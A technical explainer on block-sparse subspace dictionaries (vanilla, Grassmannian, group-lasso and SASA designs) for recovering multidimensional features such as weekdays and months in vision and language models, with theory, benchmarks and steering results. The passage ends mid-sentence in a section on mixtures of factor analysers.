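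The model also treats every token separately, which may suit images better than text. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect block sparsity to be the wrong prior in some domains, and *Structuring Sparsity* lists language and video as likely examples. Even so, Dalili and Mahdavi have trained such dictionaries on two language models.

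### One training step

Finding the best set of active blocks exactly is NP-hard in general, so trained dictionaries use an encoder that approximates the answer in a single pass. Suppose there are $G$ blocks of $r$ directions each. The simplest design processes an activation as follows:

1. Encode the activation into $r$ numbers per block, $p_g = E_g h + b_g$.
2. Compute the length of each block's code, $\lVert p_g\rVert_2$.
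3. Keep the $k$ blocks with the longest codes, setting $z_g = p_g$ for those and $z_g = 0$ for the rest.
4. Decode the sum of the active blocks, $\hat h = \sum_g D_g z_g$.
5. Compute the loss $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2$ and update the encoder and decoder by gradient descent.

Suppose an activation mentions Friday, and three blocks of size two have these codes:

| Block | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|
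| Weekday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 |
| Second | (0.70, 0.10) | 0.71 |
| Third | (0.30, −0.60) | 0.67 |

With $k=1$, the dictionary keeps both weekday coordinates. A rule that kept the two individual numbers with the largest absolute values would keep −0.90 from the weekday block and 0.70 from the second. On the weekday circle, −0.90 on the first axis fits Thursday and Friday equally well, so that rule would lose the distinction between them. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes block selection as sparse across concepts and dense within each one.

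### Why selection uses length, and why there is no ReLU

A block has no preferred axes, so whether it is selected should not depend on how its axes are rotated. The selection rule can therefore use only the code's distance from the origin. If we instead ranked blocks by the sum of the absolute values of the code's coordinates, Monday at $(1, 0)$ would score 1.00 and Friday would score 1.33, although both lie on the same circle. The weekday block would then be more likely to switch on for Friday only because of how its axes are oriented.

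In a trained block, the length therefore shows how strongly the variable is present, and the position within the subspace shows its value. The learned axes are arbitrary, so *Structuring Sparsity* runs PCA on each block's decoded contributions and plots the position along the resulting components.

Applying a ReLU to each coordinate would undo much of this, because two non-negative coordinates can describe only a quarter of their plane. With the weekday axes used so far, Monday and Tuesday would stay unchanged. Wednesday and Thursday would both move onto the second axis, Sunday would move onto the first, and Friday and Saturday would both become $(0,0)$.

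Whatever the angle between two decoder directions, their non-negative combinations fill a wedge narrower than half the plane, so a circle around the origin can't fit inside it. The block designs below therefore allow positive and negative codes, and Fel and colleagues report that removing the ReLU mattered in all three of their designs.

Every block's subspace passes through the origin, so if the plane containing the weekday circle does not, the block needs three directions instead of two to represent the circle. An offset shared by the whole dictionary can't replace the third direction, because it would also be added for tokens with no weekday.

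### Four designs

*Structuring Sparsity* introduces three block-sparse featurizers: vanilla, Grassmannian and group lasso. Dalili and Mahdavi call their design a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). All four have a linear decoder and minimise reconstruction error, but they differ as follows.

| Design | Code before selection | Active blocks | Decoder constraint | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
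| Vanilla | $E_g h + b_g$ | $k$ longest codes | $\lVert D_g\rVert_F \le 1$ | None |
| Grassmannian | $\gamma D_g^\top h$ | $k$ longest codes | $D_g^\top D_g = I_r$ | None |
| Group lasso | $E_g h + b_g$ | Codes longer than $\theta_g$ | None stated | $\lambda\sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert_2$ |
| SASA | $E_g h$ | $k$ longest codes | Unit-length columns | $\lambda_{\dim}\sum_g \lVert D_g E_g\rVert_*$ |

The **vanilla** version has separate encoders and decoders, and the squared entries of each block's decoder $D_g$ may sum to at most 1. Without this limit, training could double a block's code and halve its decoder, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but give the block an advantage in selection.

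The vanilla design has a weaker version of the same problem inside each block. Stretching one coordinate of the code and shrinking the matching decoder column by the same factor leaves the block's contribution unchanged, but makes the code longer for some values of the variable than for others. A weekday block could then activate more easily for some days than for others.

**Grassmannian.** The Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The design named after it avoids that distortion by keeping the columns of each $D_g$ orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one) and reusing them in the encoder. The length of a code then equals the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace, apart from the common scale $\gamma$. Gradient updates gradually break the perpendicularity, so every 20 steps training makes the columns orthonormal again with a QR decomposition.

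Sharing the matrix roughly halves the number of parameters, but if two subspaces overlap, the code for one includes part of the other's contribution. A separate encoder could learn to reduce this interference.

**Group lasso.** Here there is no fixed number of active blocks. Each block has a learned threshold $\theta_g$, and its code is shortened by that amount:

$$z_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert p_g\rVert_2},\ 0\right)p_g.$$

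With a threshold of 0.3, the Friday code shrinks from length 1 to 0.7 but keeps its angle. Shrinking each coordinate by 0.3 instead would give $(-0.60, -0.13)$ and rotate the point by 13 degrees, about a quarter of the angle between adjacent days.

The group-lasso penalty adds up the lengths of the codes, so every point on a unit circle receives the same penalty. This removes the advantage that extra diagonal directions have under an $\ell_1$ penalty. During training, *Structuring Sparsity* applies the penalty only when more blocks are active than a chosen target, which controls the number of active blocks better than adjusting $\lambda$ alone.

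**SASA** is close to the vanilla design but adds a penalty on rank. The matrix $W_g = D_g E_g$ maps an activation to the block's contribution when the block is active. Its singular values measure how strongly it passes each of up to $r$ independent directions, and the nuclear norm $\lVert W_g\rVert_*$ is their sum. Penalising this sum tends to remove directions that contribute little to the reconstruction. In principle, a block with six available directions can then represent a circle using only two.

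### What the recovery theorem proves

A block large enough for a variable can represent all of it, but training may still divide the variable among several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) accordingly describes the richer structure as a possibility that the architecture allows. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a stronger result for SASA in a simplified setting:

- The activations contain a single feature, with no noise, that spans $q \ge 2$ dimensions.
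- They are spread uniformly over the full sphere of radius $t$ in the feature's subspace.
- Exactly one block is active on each input, and each block has at least $q$ directions.
- The weight of the rank penalty satisfies $0 < \lambda_{\dim} < t^2/q$.

At every global minimum of the average loss, the same block is then active for almost every input, and its map is

$$W = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\dim}\,q}{2t^2}\right)P,$$

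where $P$ is the projection onto the feature's subspace. SASA thus recovers the whole subspace but slightly shrinks the contribution.

The unit circle illustrates why one block has a lower loss than two. With $\lambda_{\dim} = 0.1$, the best single block uses the map $0.9P$, which gives a reconstruction error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If two blocks divide the circle, each handling the points closest to one of the two axes, the total rises to 0.33 even with the best map for each half. The rank penalty counts each block's map in full, however often the block is active, so any overlap between the two maps is counted twice.

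The proof generalizes this to an inequality. Let $M_g$ be the average of $hh^\top$ over all inputs, with zero in place of $hh^\top$ for inputs not sent to block $g$. These matrices sum to $(t^2/q)P$. If two or more blocks share the inputs, the largest eigenvalue of each $M_g$ is strictly below $t^2/q$, so the penalty is strictly larger than the reconstruction requires.

This argument depends on the rank penalty. If $\lambda_{\dim} = 0$, or in the vanilla design, one block and two blocks can both reconstruct the circle perfectly, and the loss favours neither. The group-lasso penalty doesn't favour either, because a given point's code has the same norm whichever block handles it. In these designs, any pressure against two blocks sharing the circle comes mainly from the limited number of blocks in the dictionary.

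The theorem's assumptions also exclude some real variables, such as weekdays represented as isolated points and variables that trace thin winding curves. The bound on the number of single directions does not cover these cases either. The theorem also describes global minima, which gradient descent may not reach.

The largest gap is the lack of a proof that the encoder selects the correct blocks under superposition. Real activations contain many features at once, so the encoder has to pick out several blocks from their sum. Dalili and Mahdavi exclude this case from their theorem.

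There is a guarantee for an easier problem. Suppose we already know the dictionary, its blocks have orthonormal columns, and there is no noise. Block orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one block at a time according to what remains unexplained, then finds the right $k$ blocks whenever

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest inner product between unit vectors from two different blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi take this condition from the journal version of *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009).

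Even this guarantee doesn't cover dictionaries of the size they train. Their main GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 blocks of six directions in a 768-dimensional space, with 20 blocks active. For this dictionary, the condition requires $\mu$ to be below 0.026. But the Welch bound, which limits how close to perpendicular a large set of directions can be, implies that any 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute inner product of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of this shape can meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the encoder may still choose blocks well in practice, but that has to be tested.

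### Description length

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to block size. In *Structuring Sparsity*, reconstruction of activations from the vision model DINOv3 improved with larger blocks, more blocks and more active blocks alike, so choosing by this measure would always favour the largest dictionary. The paper therefore also compares description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to within a fixed error $\delta$:

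$$L_\delta(h) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\text{code}) + L_\delta(\text{residual}) + \frac{L(\text{dictionary})}{N}.$$

The first three terms are the description lengths of the set of active blocks, the coefficients within those blocks, and the reconstruction error. The last term is the description length of the dictionary divided by $N$, the number of activations that use it.

A number in the code or residual with variance $v$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(v/\delta)$ bits to encode if $v$ is larger than the permitted error $\delta$, and no bits otherwise. For example, a coordinate whose variance is 16 times the permitted error takes 2 bits. With larger blocks, the residual usually needs fewer bits and the code needs more.

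The GPT-2 comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi shows how large the naming cost can be. Both kinds of dictionary have 24,576 decoder columns and 120 active numbers per token, but they organise them differently:

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{20} \approx 179 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\binom{24576}{120} \approx 1089 \text{ bits}.$$

Naming one unit takes about nine bits in either case. The block dictionary uses 910 fewer bits because it names 20 units instead of 120. Its 179 bits would be enough to name only 15 of the single directions.

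This saving holds only if the blocks match the features. If most features have one dimension, 20 blocks can represent only about 20 of them without combining features, while 120 single directions can represent many more. The missing features then enlarge the residual, which offsets the saving.

The formula also treats every set of active units as equally likely, so it overestimates the number of bits needed for single directions that tend to be active together. When several latents tile a variable, one active latent makes its neighbours easier to predict, so a better code could specify the active latents in fewer than 1,089 bits.

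On DINOv3, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian design and one to three for the vanilla one. The best size tended to fall as the number of blocks grew. The minima were shallow, so this trend is more reliable than any particular value. Each curve keeps the number of active blocks fixed while their size grows. A dictionary with four-dimensional blocks therefore has four times as many active numbers as the single-direction dictionary on the same curve, and it needs at least as many bits to specify which blocks are active. Where larger blocks shorten the description, they do so by reducing the residual.

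The permitted error also affects the result. *Structuring Sparsity* mainly allows an error of 20% of the variance, because image classification and segmentation barely worsened until the error exceeded that level. Depth estimation needed the error to stay below about 10%. A language-model dictionary would need its own limit, based on how much error the model can have before its predictions worsen too much.

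### Choosing the block size

If blocks are too small for a variable, the dictionary splits it across several of them. With blocks of size two, the four-dimensional curve of months needs at least two blocks. In one natural split, the first block captures the plane where the curve goes around once, and the second captures the plane where it goes around twice. The first block would distinguish all 12 months, but the second would give January and July the same code because they are half a year apart. Someone who looked only at the second block might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two months.

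A block that is too large can merge unrelated variables, as the GPT-2 calendar block mentioned earlier may have done. Merging can lower the loss. In a date such as "Monday, March 3", the weekday and month appear close together, so one activation may contain both. A merged block would use one of the $k$ available places instead of two, leaving the other free for a different feature.

The rank penalty doesn't prevent one block from covering two separate sets of directions. If the weekday and month planes are perpendicular, the singular values have the same sum whether or not the planes share a block. The penalty does discourage two blocks from covering the same directions.

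When the number of active values is fixed, larger blocks also mean fewer active blocks. With 120 active values, there can be 60 active blocks of size two, 20 of size six or 15 of size eight. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the effect on absorption, in which other units represent a feature in place of its main unit. Reducing the block size from six to two raised average absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% for families such as weekdays and countries, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% for the first letter of a word.

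The result can also reverse. In a dictionary half as large, with only 30 active numbers, the same reduction in block size increased the number of active blocks from 5 to 15. Absorption of first letters fell from 14.9% to 7.7%, while absorption of families rose from 7.9% to 19.3%. No single block size is best for both kinds of feature, so someone interested in weekdays should choose the size using similar variables.

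The earlier tests can catch both splitting, which is a failure of completeness, and merging, which is a failure of exclusivity. If other blocks help predict the variable's value, that suggests splitting. If a swap also changes an unrelated variable, that suggests merging, as does a low separability index.

### Active blocks, rank and unused blocks

The number of active blocks should roughly match the number of features present, which varies from token to token. A rule that always keeps $k$ blocks drops features when more than $k$ are present, and adds blocks that may be fitting noise when fewer are. The group-lasso design avoids this by letting the number of blocks vary. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their Mistral 7B dictionary, which has 4,096 blocks of size eight, by selecting blocks across a whole batch, with an average of 10 per token. After training, they switched to a fixed threshold on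 length so that the blocks active on one token no longer depended on the other tokens in the batch.

To avoid choosing the exact block size, one can make blocks larger than needed and use a rank penalty to remove the unused directions. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with blocks of size ten on synthetic features with one to eight dimensions. They defined the effective rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares.

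| Rank penalty | Rank for 1-dimensional features | Rank for 8-dimensional features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| On | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

The penalty lowered the rank where it was too high and left the larger features almost unchanged. But a one-dimensional feature still had a rank of 4.2, so the effective rank of a SASA block can't be read as the dimension of its variable.

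Even without a rank penalty, blocks may also leave some of their dimensions unused. When *Structuring Sparsity* allowed 16 dimensions per block on DINOv3, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 60% to 66% of them by one measure of effective rank, and group-lasso blocks used only about 17%. Stable rank, another measure that gives less weight to minor directions, levelled off at around three. Estimates of a block's dimension therefore depend on both the type of block and the measure.

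A block outside the top $k$ receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a block that is never selected cannot improve. For the vanilla design, *Structuring Sparsity* initializes the encoder as a scaled transpose of the decoder, with codes of about the right length, which prevents most unused blocks. It also describes an auxiliary loss that trains the next $k$ blocks in the ranking to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

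SASA's auxiliary loss applies only to coordinates that have been inactive for 100 training steps in GPT-2 or 1,000 in Mistral. It selects those with the largest encoder outputs, up to 384 in GPT-2 or 256 in Mistral, and trains them on the remaining error. Unlike the main selection rule, this step depends on the axes inside each block, because it selects coordinates by their individual values.

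## What subspace dictionaries recover in practice

Researchers can check directly whether a dictionary trained on synthetic activations has found the true features, because those features are known. For real models, they have to rely on evidence from codes, classifiers and interventions.

### Known manifolds in synthetic sums

*Structuring Sparsity* built a test from 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are straight segments, and the other half are curved shapes from seven families: circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation is the sum of four features chosen at random, with no noise. All the features have the same typical size, so a dictionary can't lower its loss by concentrating on the largest.

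After training a subspace dictionary on 300,000 activations, the paper matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicts when that factor is present. It then measured how much of the variance in the factor's contribution that block alone reconstructs ($R^2$), using held-out activations that contain the factor. A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no blocks, so the paper used the SAE's best-fitting latents for each factor, up to the number of dimensions the factor spans.

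| Method | Mean $R^2$ per factor |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces (ceiling) | 0.99 |
| Vanilla, Grassmannian and group-lasso blocks | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

SMixAE and the mixture of factor analysers also use multidimensional units, but SMixAE restricts the signs of its codes, and the mixture treats each activation as coming from one region instead of as a sum.

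Half the factors are segments, which a single direction can represent, so the averages partly hide how well each method handles curves. This matters little for the block designs, because their curved factors must have averaged at least 0.86 even if every segment scored a perfect 1.

The test data come from the same model that motivated the block penalty, so the test shows that training can find the right blocks when that model is true. The recovery theorem for a single feature left this open. The test provides no evidence that real activations have this form. The paper also reports each method at its best setting from a sweep, but a similar sweep on a real model would have no true factors to score against.

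The score mainly measures completeness, so a block could score well without being exclusive. If a block holds two unrelated factors in separate directions, then when one is present, the other is present only 2.4% of the time, so merging them lowers the $R^2$ by only about 0.02.

### Splitting across blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* repeated the test on a similar set of 128 factors and got a lower score. Its Grassmannian dictionary had 256 blocks of size three, with four active at once, and reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.77. An SAE with as many parameters reached 0.36, or 0.65 after its latents were regrouped with the better of two methods. In a version where some factors tended to occur together, the block dictionary stayed at 0.77 while the better regrouping method fell to 0.59. The paper doesn't explain why 0.77 is below the original scores, but less tuning is one possible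 reason, since the paper mostly used one fixed setting.

The main failure was splitting, where a factor is spread over more than one block. In ten runs that differed only in their random seed, a factor usually needed one or two blocks to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, and some factors didn't reach it with eight. Different factors split in different runs, and each was captured by a single block in at least one run. So no factor was inherently too hard for a single block to capture, but one training run is weak evidence about any particular variable.

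When two blocks split a factor, they usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of it, as if one held the horizontal coordinate of a circle and the other the vertical, whereas single latents tile a curve. In 83 such pairs of blocks tracked through training, both blocks began to specialise in the factor at about the same time, then moved apart.

Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even with exactly one block per factor. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse. With eight active blocks for four factors, no single block captured a whole factor. This is a concern for real models because nobody knows how many features are present on a given token.

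The paper's remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. Two blocks that share a factor then can't be chosen together, which pushes each to learn the whole factor. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the data with correlated factors.

### Curve orientation in an image classifier

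The clearest example of a single block capturing a circular variable comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early layers contain neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so does each latent of a standard SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* trained a Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of size 16 and found one block that stays active at every orientation.

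As a synthetic curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. This loop splits into harmonics, each with its own plane. The contribution goes around once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first plane alone distinguishes all orientations, while the second gives the same code to curves 180 degrees apart, which explains an earlier observation that some curve neurons repeat their response every 180 degrees.

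Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the higher ones could be an artefact. In the paper's control test, the block received an input containing only the first harmonic, plus noise with the same energy as everything removed. The second and third harmonics then held 0.04% of the variance each, so the original 18% and 12% come from the network.

The block passes the tests for activity and for separate codes, but it doesn't reproduce the harmonics of the representation in their original proportions. The first three harmonics hold 44%, 26% and 17% of the variance in the block's input response, while its output is closer to a plain circle. The paper reports no experiment that changes the block's code and measures the effect on the classifier's output, so there is no causal evidence for this block.

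### How many dimensions the blocks use

The DINOv3 blocks mentioned earlier had an average stable rank between two and four, even when they could use 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues report this as an average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. They suggest that the low rank reflects the three-dimensional scenes that images depict.

A block with a stable rank of three can need more than three directions to capture most of its variance. The stable rank of a set of codes is their total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is largest, so weaker directions add little to it. If each harmonic of the curve block divides its variance evenly between two axes, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4. It still needs six directions to capture 89% of its variance.

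*Structuring Sparsity* also found blocks for illumination, an ordered variable. It rendered twelve 3D models with the sun at different angles and heights, then ranked DINOv3 blocks by how closely they varied with the lighting. For all twelve models, one block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. The length of the first block's code followed the true brightness at every sun height, and positions within the block were ordered by degree of illumination.

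The blocks were chosen by how well they fit these images, so a good fit on the same images is less surprising. Testing them on new objects would be a stronger test. The length result also needs only one number, so it doesn't show that brightness requires a subspace.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found that most features in the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP were split across several blocks of size three, so removing a feature's effect meant removing quite a few blocks at once. A block for curve orientation or light is therefore better seen as a favorable example than as a typical result.

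### Families of words in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi provide the main evidence on language models. They compared their main SASA dictionary with three standard designs on GPT-2, giving all four the same training text, number of decoder columns and target number of active values.

Most of the tests use ten families of words: weekdays, months, seasons, numbers, countries, US cities, languages, colours, directions and animals. For each family, a trained linear classifier predicts which member is present from the units that best detect the family, either one six-dimensional SASA block or up to six separate latents.

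The benchmark also measures absorption, in which other units represent a feature in place of its main units. A linear probe finds a direction that indicates, for example, that a token is a weekday. The main units should account for the activation's projection onto this direction. If they account for too little, and up to three other units together supply at least 40% of the projection, the benchmark counts those units' contribution as absorption. Mean absorption is the average of this contribution, expressed as a share. Full absorption is the share of cases in which every main unit is inactive and another unit supplies at least 40% of the projection by itself.

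| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the family member, 6 columns | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting the family member, 24 columns | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Mean absorption, word families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Full absorption, word families (lower is better) | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Mean absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Cross-entropy score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
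| Automatic explanation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that a block holds more of a variable than an equal number of separate latents. But accuracy rises from 86.2% to 94.8% when the classifier can use up to four blocks, so other blocks contain information that the first one lacks. A typical family is still partly split under the completeness test. The figures are averages over ten families, so they don't show how well the weekday block does by itself.

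The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation. Replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%, and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. SASA loses 1.3% of this range and the best SAE loses 0.3%, so SASA's reconstructions worsen the predictions about four times as much.

For the explanation score, a language model describes a unit from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the unit is active. SASA's blocks may be just as coherent despite their lower score, because a block that covers several related values may be harder to describe in one sentence than a latent for Monday. The score also uses only the length of the block's contribution, so it ignores the position inside the block.

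### Active blocks and block size

SASA's advantage depends on how many values are active per token. The next table gives mean absorption for word families in the GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 columns.

| Active values | Active SASA blocks | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 5.5% | 32.0% |
| 120 | 20 | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| 240 | 40 | 45.7% | 54.3% |

Absorption increases with the number of active blocks, as splitting did in the synthetic test. With 240 active values, full absorption for SASA is only 0.8%, so the main block is almost always active, but other blocks supply a large part of the family's representation. Checking that the main block is active for every weekday would not detect their contribution.

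SASA's advantage is less reliable for first letters. With 60 active values, BatchTopK has lower mean absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). The first letter of a word is one of 26 categories with no obvious circular or curved arrangement, so there is less reason to expect a subspace to help.

Reducing the block size from six to two in the main dictionary nearly doubled mean absorption for word families but raised it only slightly for first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi tested more block sizes on a dictionary half as large, keeping 120 values active throughout.

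| Block size | Active blocks | Family absorption | Member prediction, 24 columns | Cross-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 51.4% | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 30 | 36.0% | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 20 | 25.5% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 15 | 5.1% | 91.4% | 98.4% |

Larger blocks reduce absorption here but make reconstruction slightly worse. The largest blocks also predict the member least accurately, so low absorption does not guarantee that a block distinguishes the values well. With 240 active values, the trend reverses at the end, and absorption rises from 36.6% at size six to 50.5% at size eight.

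A separate synthetic experiment shows a similar trade-off, where blocks capture 16-dimensional features better but one-dimensional features worse. With 32 active values, SASA blocks of size eight explained 83% of the variance of 16-dimensional features, compared with 47% for a TopK SAE. For one-dimensional features, SASA explained 92% and the TopK SAE 99.6%.

### The months in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary with blocks of size eight for Mistral 7B and examined how it represents the months. Eight blocks responded selectively to month names. Two of them were each the largest contributor at some point on the ring of months, and together these two accounted for 67% of the eight blocks' activity. In the standard SAE, 77 latents responded selectively to month names, and the 12 that were each the largest contributor at some point on the ring accounted for 28% of the 77 latents'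 activity.

In the more important of the two blocks, the average codes for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. This block therefore distinguishes all the months and preserves their cycle, which no single latent in the SAE could do. But it holds only part of the representation, because a second block dominates for some months and the other six blocks are also active.

The contrast between 12 latents and two blocks can't be attributed to block structure alone, because the two dictionaries differ in other ways. The SAE has twice as many decoder columns, was trained on twice as much text, and activates 285 latents per token on average, compared with 80 values for SASA. Its $\ell_1$ penalty also favours splitting.

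### Which month, or only that it is a month?

The steering experiments on Mistral use prompts that repeat a sentence but stop before its last word, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Dalili and Mahdavi change the activation at the first "Monday" and measure the total probability of all seven weekday names as the next word. They do the same with the twelve month names.

Removing the activation's component in the month block's subspace lowers the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, about as large a drop as for weekdays. Since much of the probability remains, the model can still get the category from somewhere else, perhaps from another block at the same position or from information that layers before the intervention had already copied to later tokens.

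To add a category, they replace the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and add the block's average contribution for months or weekdays. At twice the average strength, month names rise from 5.6% to 78.7% and weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. They computed the average from four sentence templates and tested it on twelve others, so the effect extends beyond the original four.

They also tried each vector on the other category's sentences, again at double strength:

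| Sentences | Vector added | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for months | None | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Written for months | Weekday | 7.2% | 43.4% |
| Written for weekdays | None | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Written for weekdays | Month | 56.8% | 8.7% |

Each vector mainly promotes its own category, even in a sentence that calls for the other. This is good evidence that the two blocks are exclusive with respect to each other.

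These results don't show that the interventions can control which month or weekday the model names. The added vector is an average over all the names, so it can't single out March or Friday. The appendix on interventions describes only additions and removals, not swapping one member's code for another's within a block. The paper does report that moving an activation around the ring of months or days changes the model's calendar predictions, but that ring comes from PCA on the original activations, not from a SASA block.

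The missing test is the swap described earlier, applied to a single block. It would replace the weekday block's contribution with its contribution from a prompt about another day, and it would be easy to run. Until someone runs it, there is better causal evidence that the plane Engels and colleagues assembled from ordinary SAE latents is a weekday variable in Mistral than there is for any SASA block, because moving within that plane changed which day the model gave.

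Image generation provides some evidence that position within a block controls how a concept appears. *Structuring Sparsity* trained a Grassmannian dictionary on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and found a block for pretzels. Holding the block at different positions during generation produced pretzels with different twists and braids. In similar grids of images for hats and cups of coffee, the images varied smoothly from one position to the next. The evidence consists of example images without a score, and the variation has no known true values to compare it with.

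### One GPT-2 block for the whole calendar

Block 1473 is the GPT-2 calendar block mentioned earlier. Days, months, years and seasons fall in different regions of a PCA plot of its six-dimensional codes, so the block encodes the type of calendar term as well as its presence. Its five strongest activations in the web text that Dalili and Mahdavi examined are all on weekdays.

The block may contain all the information about the weekday, even though it isn't exclusive to the weekday. Confirming this would require checking all seven days separately and testing whether other blocks improve the prediction of the day.

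The search for the calendar block ranked blocks by how well they separate calendar terms of every kind from other words, so a block for weekdays alone would have ranked lower for missing the months and years. The result shows that the dictionary contains a broad calendar block, but it may also contain a narrower one for weekdays.

A second plot places the months of block 1473 on a circle with the seasons among them. It is weaker evidence than it looks because Dalili and Mahdavi fitted the projection to put the twelve months at evenly spaced points in calendar order. The plot therefore needs the same shuffled-label control as the circular probe. Each season's position is the average of its months' positions, so the seasons land in the right places automatically.

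Other blocks are similarly broad. One in Mistral responds to cities, countries and continents, and one in GPT-2 responds to sports, championships and awards. Within each block, the categories lie in separate regions. No one has tested whether a city's country can be changed in the Mistral block without changing its continent, or the reverse.

The synthetic experiments suggest one cause of such merging. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found blocks of size three that each contained up to three separate one-dimensional features. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions was meant to prevent this, but none of the four selection rules tested matched features to blocks of the right size. Once a block had learned a feature early in training, moving that feature to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

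### Newer dictionaries and ordered variables

A block-sparse dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B, released in July 2026, has 2,048 blocks of 64 dimensions, with 16 blocks active per token (*bsf_071226*, 2026). It explains 84.8% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for an SAE with 80 active latents. But its 16 active blocks contain 1,024 values, almost 13 times as many as the SAE uses, so this doesn't show that blocks are more efficient. Blocks that large could also easily combine the weekday with other calendar information. The model card reports how well automatic descriptions predict each block's activity, but it doesn't include a test of a circular or ordinal variable.

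*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) applies block dictionaries to models that predict driving scenes, comparing 1,024 blocks of size four with 4,096 single latents. Each method selects 64 units per token, so the blocks again have more active values (256 instead of 64).

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports block features for a robot's sense of its own position and for progress through a task. Progress is ordered and does not wrap around, so it resembles age or year more closely than months do. Fel and colleagues had expected robot models to need a different design because the models' activations follow a path through time.

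There is much less evidence that subspace dictionaries recover ordinal variables in language models. Numbers are among the ten families in the GPT-2 tests, but the classifier treats them as unrelated labels, so mistaking 3 for 4 counts the same as mistaking 3 for 9. Years appear in block 1473 only as one of four categories. Dalili and Mahdavi moved Mistral's activations along a curve for age, which made "senior" more likely relative to "child", but they found that curve with PCA and did not identify a SASA block that contains it.

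## Mixtures, quadratic latents, partitions and fitted curves

A block-sparse dictionary assumes that each activation is a sum of points from a few subspaces through the origin. Other methods make different assumptions. Most of them still learn their units from unlabelled activations, but the last one in the table fits a curve through labelled averages.

| Method | Assumed shape | What fitting minimises | One unit |
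|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | Separate regions, each a flattened Gaussian cloud | Negative log-likelihood of the activations | A region, with its centre and local directions |
| SMixAE | A sum of contributions from small "experts" | Reconstruction error | An expert with a bottleneck of a few numbers |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Regions bounded by quadratic surfaces | Error in rebuilding all pairwise products of coordinates | A quadratic latent |
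| Neighbour distance minimisation | Perpendicular subspaces that fill the whole space | Distance to the nearest neighbour inside each subspace | One subspace of the partition |
| SpaDE | Clusters of different dimensions | Reconstruction error | A latent tied to one prototype point |
| Fitted curve | A smooth curve through average activations | Bending, while passing through every average | The curve, with one coordinate |

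### Regions with their own centres

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is a statistical model from the 1990s that divides activation space into regions. In this model, each activation comes from a single region $c$, chosen with probability $\pi_c$, and is a random point from that region's Gaussian cloud:

$$h = \mu_c + W_c\,y + \xi, \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

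$\mu_c$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_c$ are its local directions, and $y$ is the position along them. The noise covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal and the same for all regions. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed activations, with no sparsity penalty or separate reconstruction term.

For a new activation, Bayes' rule gives each region a responsibility $r_c(h)$, the probability that the activation came from that region. The responsibilities sum to 1, and the reconstruction is the weighted average

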